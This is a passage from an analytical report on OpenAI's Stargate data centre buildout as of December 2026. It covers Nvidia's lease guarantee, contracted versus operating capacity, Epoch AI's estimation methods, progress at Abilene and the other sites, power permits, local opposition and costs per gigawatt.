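Nvidia's guarantee, like Oracle's lease at Abilene, reassures lenders who doubt that OpenAI will pay rent for decades. Under the terms described in Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, SB Energy looks for another tenant or a buyer if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay. Nvidia then pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers. If the minimum were $60 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $40 billion, for example, Nvidia would owe $20 billion. Its total payments cannot exceed $105 billion, down from the roughly $250 billion it had considered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data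 center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026).

OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. Nvidia would also be most likely to have to pay when demand for AI computing was weak and other tenants were hard to find. In return for the guarantee, Nvidia becomes the campus's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the first 4.25 GW could bring in as much as $200 billion of revenue (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). Huang denied that the arrangement was circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers. But Nvidia now owns shares in the tenant, has invested in the landlord and guarantees the lease, so its sales at the site depend partly on its own support.

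The guarantee does not pay for construction. It takes effect in stages as data centres become ready for service, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*. Until then, SB Energy and its backers bear the risk that the campus is late or never finished. If Nvidia does not take up its option on the remaining capacity, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

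SB Energy has little experience to offset that risk. When it filed to go public in September 2026, it had no operating data centres and had not begun building the Ohio campus, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). Another SoftBank affiliate is responsible for the gas plants, which had no financing or contracts. Rooprai and Bautzer's sources expected the share sale to supply some of the equity for the campus, with loans and perhaps bonds to follow. But SB Energy has since considered postponing the sale to December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

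OpenAI still wants more control over the hardware in the data centres it rents. Eastmoney's *OpenAI计划打造定制芯片数据中心 已与软银旗下SB Energy开始洽谈* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in talks in early December 2026 to install about 300 MW of its own Jalapeño chips in an SB Energy data centre. Milam County is the more likely location because Nvidia has exclusive rights in Ohio.

### Has OpenAI reached 10 gigawatts?

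In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specified that the figure counts signed contracts. OpenAI has far less capacity than that in use.

OpenAI was years ahead of the 2029 deadline but missed the one it set in September 2025, when it and its partners promised to secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year. It reached about 7.5 GW, according to *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On* on the news aggregator Particle. The Information also reported a shortfall, and described the target as 10 GW of commitments through SoftBank and Oracle, for delivery over three years.

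OpenAI then added more than 3 GW in 90 days, which is consistent with a starting point of about 7.5 GW. But 2 GW of that came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. If the goal had still covered only SoftBank and Oracle, OpenAI would have been at roughly 8.5 GW.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 7 GW | September 2025 | Planned capacity at Abilene, the five new sites and CoreWeave's projects |
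| About 7.5 GW | End of 2025 | Commitments towards the 10 GW target, apparently without Amazon or Google |
| About 2 GW | End of 2025 | Capacity available to OpenAI, according to Katti |
| Over 10 GW | April 2026 | Signed contracts in the United States, including Amazon's 2 GW |
| About 8 GW | August 2026 | IT power in the Ohio lease, signed after the April count |

Katti's 2 GW probably includes computing that OpenAI rents from Microsoft and others outside Stargate, so even that figure overstates what the Stargate sites were supplying at the time. The Ohio lease would bring the contracted total to at least 18 GW if OpenAI has dropped nothing since April. That total is approximate because the Ohio figure covers only IT power, while some earlier figures probably cover total facility power.

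## What has been built by December 2026?

Abilene is the only one of the seven original Stargate sites in the United States that is supplying OpenAI with computing. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, with 618 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates that the other two started running in November. The other six sites are still under construction, and the one in New Mexico has buildings but no electricity. Microsoft has opened the first building at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the reported location of Phase 4 of the 2024 plan.

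### How Epoch AI measures progress

The companies publish progress figures only occasionally, so much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the directory's three main sources. Satellite images show when builders clear land, finish roofs and install cooling equipment. Permit documents list generators, buildings and planned completion dates. Company statements sometimes give the power or the number of chips.

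Cooling equipment is a good guide to a building's capacity because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's staff count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the building's IT power. They usually multiply IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others to get total facility power. When they checked the cooling model against other evidence, its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

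Abilene is better documented than most sites. Estimates of its total facility power from six sources range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Crusoe had reported 103 MW of IT power per building. At those figures, eight buildings would have 824 MW of IT power and need about 1.2 GW in total.

Epoch AI gives computing power in H100-equivalents so that it can compare sites with different chips. It divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations per second that a site's chips could perform by the figure for one H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵. Crusoe disclosed that each Abilene building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI counts these as 127,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. The unit measures theoretical peak performance, which chips don't reach in normal use.

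Satellite images can't show whether the chips inside a finished building are working. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, counting four buildings. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power, equivalent to about 0.3 GW of total facility power, and halved its estimate. It also moved the expected start of the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

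### Abilene

Builders began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle started delivering Nvidia's servers in June 2025. The first building was fully running around 26 September 2025 and the second by late December. Cleanview, which tracks data centres and power projects, had never measured a faster start. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the time from the first vertical construction to operation at 12 months.

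Later buildings took longer. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth in March 2026, but Cleanview found that they were still not online in June. Epoch AI dates their start to 23 May, which looks slightly too early. Oracle's chip deliveries also suggest a later date. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told analysts on 10 September that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Oracle therefore delivered about 69,000 in the quarter that ended in May, not enough to fill two buildings.

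The two quarters total 200,000 GPUs, the number four buildings should hold. This supports Magouyrk's statement that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. He also said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene.

| Abilene | Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | Capital cost (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered by 10 September, according to Oracle | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
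| Running from 1 November, according to Epoch AI | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

The evidence for the last two buildings is weaker, and Oracle gave no date for them. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025. It assumed that Building 3 had started seven months later, in April, which would mean Building 8 started in October. But Epoch AI's timeline now has Building 3 starting in late May, which would move Building 8 to late November. Cleanview's evidence would move it to the end of December or later, so the full 824 MW may not be running yet.

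Epoch AI ranks Abilene third in the world by IT power, at 824 MW, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW) and the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW). At 618 MW, Abilene would rank fifth.

Faults in power and cooling equipment took finished buildings at Abilene offline for days at a time in the site's first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cited. O'Brien reported that the site draws mainly on the grid and that Oracle has described the 350 MW gas plant there as a backup. However, thermal images from late March in *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (Simon, 2026) show one of the plant's ten turbines running. Texas approved the plant six days after Crusoe applied. Simon found that the state was letting AI data centres start up thousands of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review.

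### The expansion that OpenAI declined

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW but changed its mind in early 2026. Oracle still planned to go ahead for a different AI customer, The Information reported, but gave up several weeks later. Microsoft and Meta then each held talks about leasing the site, according to The Information. On 27 March, Crusoe announced that it would build two data centres there for Microsoft, with a 900 MW power plant.

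Katti, OpenAI's head of infrastructure, said the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", which doesn't explain why it preferred them. Weak demand is an unlikely reason, because other large companies wanted the site immediately and OpenAI was signing contracts for several gigawatts elsewhere. The winter outages may have contributed. Cleanview mentions them just before it discusses the cancellation but gives no evidence that they caused it.

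### The other six sites

Epoch AI expects most of the other sites to be complete at the end of 2028, but these dates are rough. For the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* takes each building's completion date from state filings and adds six months for installing and testing equipment. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year to a date in a stormwater permit. *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* allows up to a year after the local utility is due to supply full power. *OpenAI Stargate Milam* starts from the usual two to two and a half years between land clearing and 1 GW, then adds a year because delays are more likely than early finishes. Only *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* takes its date directly from a document about the site, its environmental analysis.

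| Site | Planned IT power | Latest reported stage | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | Steel frames for three of ten buildings in April 2026; work "well underway" in October | First building August 2027, last November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | Buildings up but without power, November 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
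| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | Two buildings about half roofed, July 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | Groundwork for the first of three buildings, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 300 MW (total facility power) | Some land cleared, February 2026 | Unknown |

Without Lordstown, these sites total 5.9 GW of IT power, about seven times Abilene's. At least two are behind their first published dates. In September 2025, Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave 2026 as the expected date for both Shackelford County and New Mexico. Neither site is likely to meet that date, even if it meant only the first buildings.

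Lordstown is unusual because it is mainly a factory for servers and data centre equipment, run by SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn. Epoch AI saw no large data centre under construction there in April.

OpenAI announced another project, in Georgia, in July 2026. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) gave its size as 3.2 GW. OpenAI has paused its British project and passed its Norwegian lease to Microsoft.

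### Power supply and local opposition

OpenAI's partners chose to build their own power plants because connecting to the grid can take years. In Northern Virginia, the wait has grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of private generation planned for Stargate sites. These plants also face delays, because they need permits, fuel and equipment that few developers have used on this scale.

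The Shackelford County campus has got past one of these obstacles. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way* that the power company VoltaGrid received a permit on 19 November 2026 for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW. Its earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs.

The timing was fortunate for OpenAI. In September Governor Greg Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to pause all permits for data centre projects, and approvals resumed only that week (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). Abbott has since lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised a longer pause, though she has said she can't stop data centres that already have permits.

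The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, has the most serious power problem. It is supposed to run without a grid connection on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which generate electricity from natural gas without burning it. The state twice rejected the route of the pipeline that would supply them, and *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pipeline had slipped to February 2027. The developers also need an air quality permit and had not started building the power plant as of October, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026).

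Lawmakers and community groups oppose the permit because the plant is projected to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, twice as much as Albuquerque, according to D’Ammassa (2026) in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*. In early November the developers, who had not asked for more time before, joined the state in asking to delay the public hearing, according to Gentin (2026) in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*.

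Analysts asked Oracle about delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin on the September call. Magouyrk replied that big sites open in stages and that a plan that needs every delivery to arrive on time is a "bad plan" (Kovar, 2026, *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*). He said construction was going well at both sites and Oracle was working with Wisconsin's regulators on grid power (龙, *甲骨文电话会*). Even if construction is going well, OpenAI can't use the buildings until they have electricity.

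Cleanview argues that private generation has so far been slower than using the grid. Amazon began building its New Carlisle site, which relied on grid power, around when work began on OpenAI's Abilene site. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when only two of Abilene's buildings were running. This one comparison doesn't show that the grid is always faster, because grid power is quick only where a utility has power to spare.

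Some people oppose data centres in general. Lordstown has banned future ones, and residents are fighting the Michigan project. OpenAI offered commitments to local people when it announced the Georgia campus, hoping to avoid similar disputes.

### Microsoft's Wisconsin site

Phase 4 was due to start around 2026 at Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data centre, which the company calls Fairwater, and cost up to $10 billion. Microsoft announced that the first building had started operating on 16 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the building has 369 MW of IT power and 446,000 H100-equivalents, and cost $14.0 billion. Microsoft owns the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the "likely" users, but OpenAI's share of the building is unknown.

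The heise online article *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* gave a much lower cost of $3.3 billion, which is too little for a site with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. It is closer to the $4.4 billion that Epoch AI's cost model gives for the first building without its servers.

Epoch AI expects a second building in February 2027 and nine more by May 2028, for a total of 2,263 MW of IT power. The May 2028 date looks optimistic because Microsoft would have to finish all nine about two years after preparing the ground, and the first building took 33 months from land clearing to operation.

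Microsoft's similar site near Atlanta is already larger, with 636 MW of IT power, and OpenAI is again a likely user, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The two Fairwater sites together have about 1,000 MW, more than Abilene, although Microsoft probably keeps some of it for its own use.

### What a gigawatt costs

The 2024 plan implied a cost of $20 billion per GW ($100 billion for 5 GW). Epoch AI's figure of $31.2 billion for Abilene comes to about $26 billion per GW of total facility power, or $38 billion per GW of IT power. The $26 billion figure is the better comparison because the plan's 5 GW was probably the whole site's power draw.

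Other published costs vary widely, mostly because some leave out the chips:

| Estimate | Cost per GW | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all sites | $38 billion (IT power) | $26 billion for servers and networks, $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works |
| Industry executives, cited by Reuters | About $50 billion | Computing capacity, with no breakdown |
| Crusoe's chief executive, cited by Cleanview | $19.2 billion | Buildings and gas plants, without chips |
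| Typical data centre, according to Cleanview | $9–11 billion | Building with power connected, without chips |
| Georgia project, from Collins's figures | About $9 billion | Probably no chips, given the price |

Crusoe's costs are about twice those of a typical data centre, partly because they include power plants. A company that uses grid power pays for generation through its electricity bills instead.

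Epoch AI applies the same $38 billion per GW to every site, so its figure for Abilene doesn't come from the project's accounts. The figure is probably too low. Epoch AI includes about $10 billion for construction at Abilene, but Crusoe and its backers raised $15 billion. At Crusoe's own rate of $19.2 billion per GW, 824 MW would cost almost $16 billion, close to the amount raised. Replacing Epoch AI's construction cost with $15 billion brings the total to about $36 billion, or $30 billion per GW of total facility power. The chips could also cost more than the $21 billion in the model, since Oracle was reportedly discussing spending up to $40 billion on them.

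At Epoch AI's price, $100 billion would buy about 3.8 GW of total facility power (2.6 GW of IT power), and 5 GW would cost $130 billion. At the higher price, $100 billion would buy about 3.3 GW. But today's chips do more computing per watt, so $100 billion would buy the equivalent of 2.8 to 3.3 million H100s, about as much computing as the 2.9 million H100s that 5 GW could have run in 2024.

Of the sites OpenAI uses or plans to use, Microsoft's in Wisconsin should come closest to 5 GW by 2028. Its projected 2,263 MW of IT power would require about 2.7 GW in total, based on Epoch AI's usual ratio of total to IT power for large cloud companies. The New Mexico site is next, with up to 2.45 GW of planned fuel cells. The Georgia campus would be bigger than either, but it probably won't overtake them by 2028, because OpenAI announced it only in July 2026 and Abilene took about two and a half years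 to approach 1.2 GW. The Ohio campus should have only its first 800 MW by 2028. According to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, Amazon has a permit for a 7.65 GW gas plant at a planned data centre in West Texas, so it could reach 5 GW at one site before OpenAI does.
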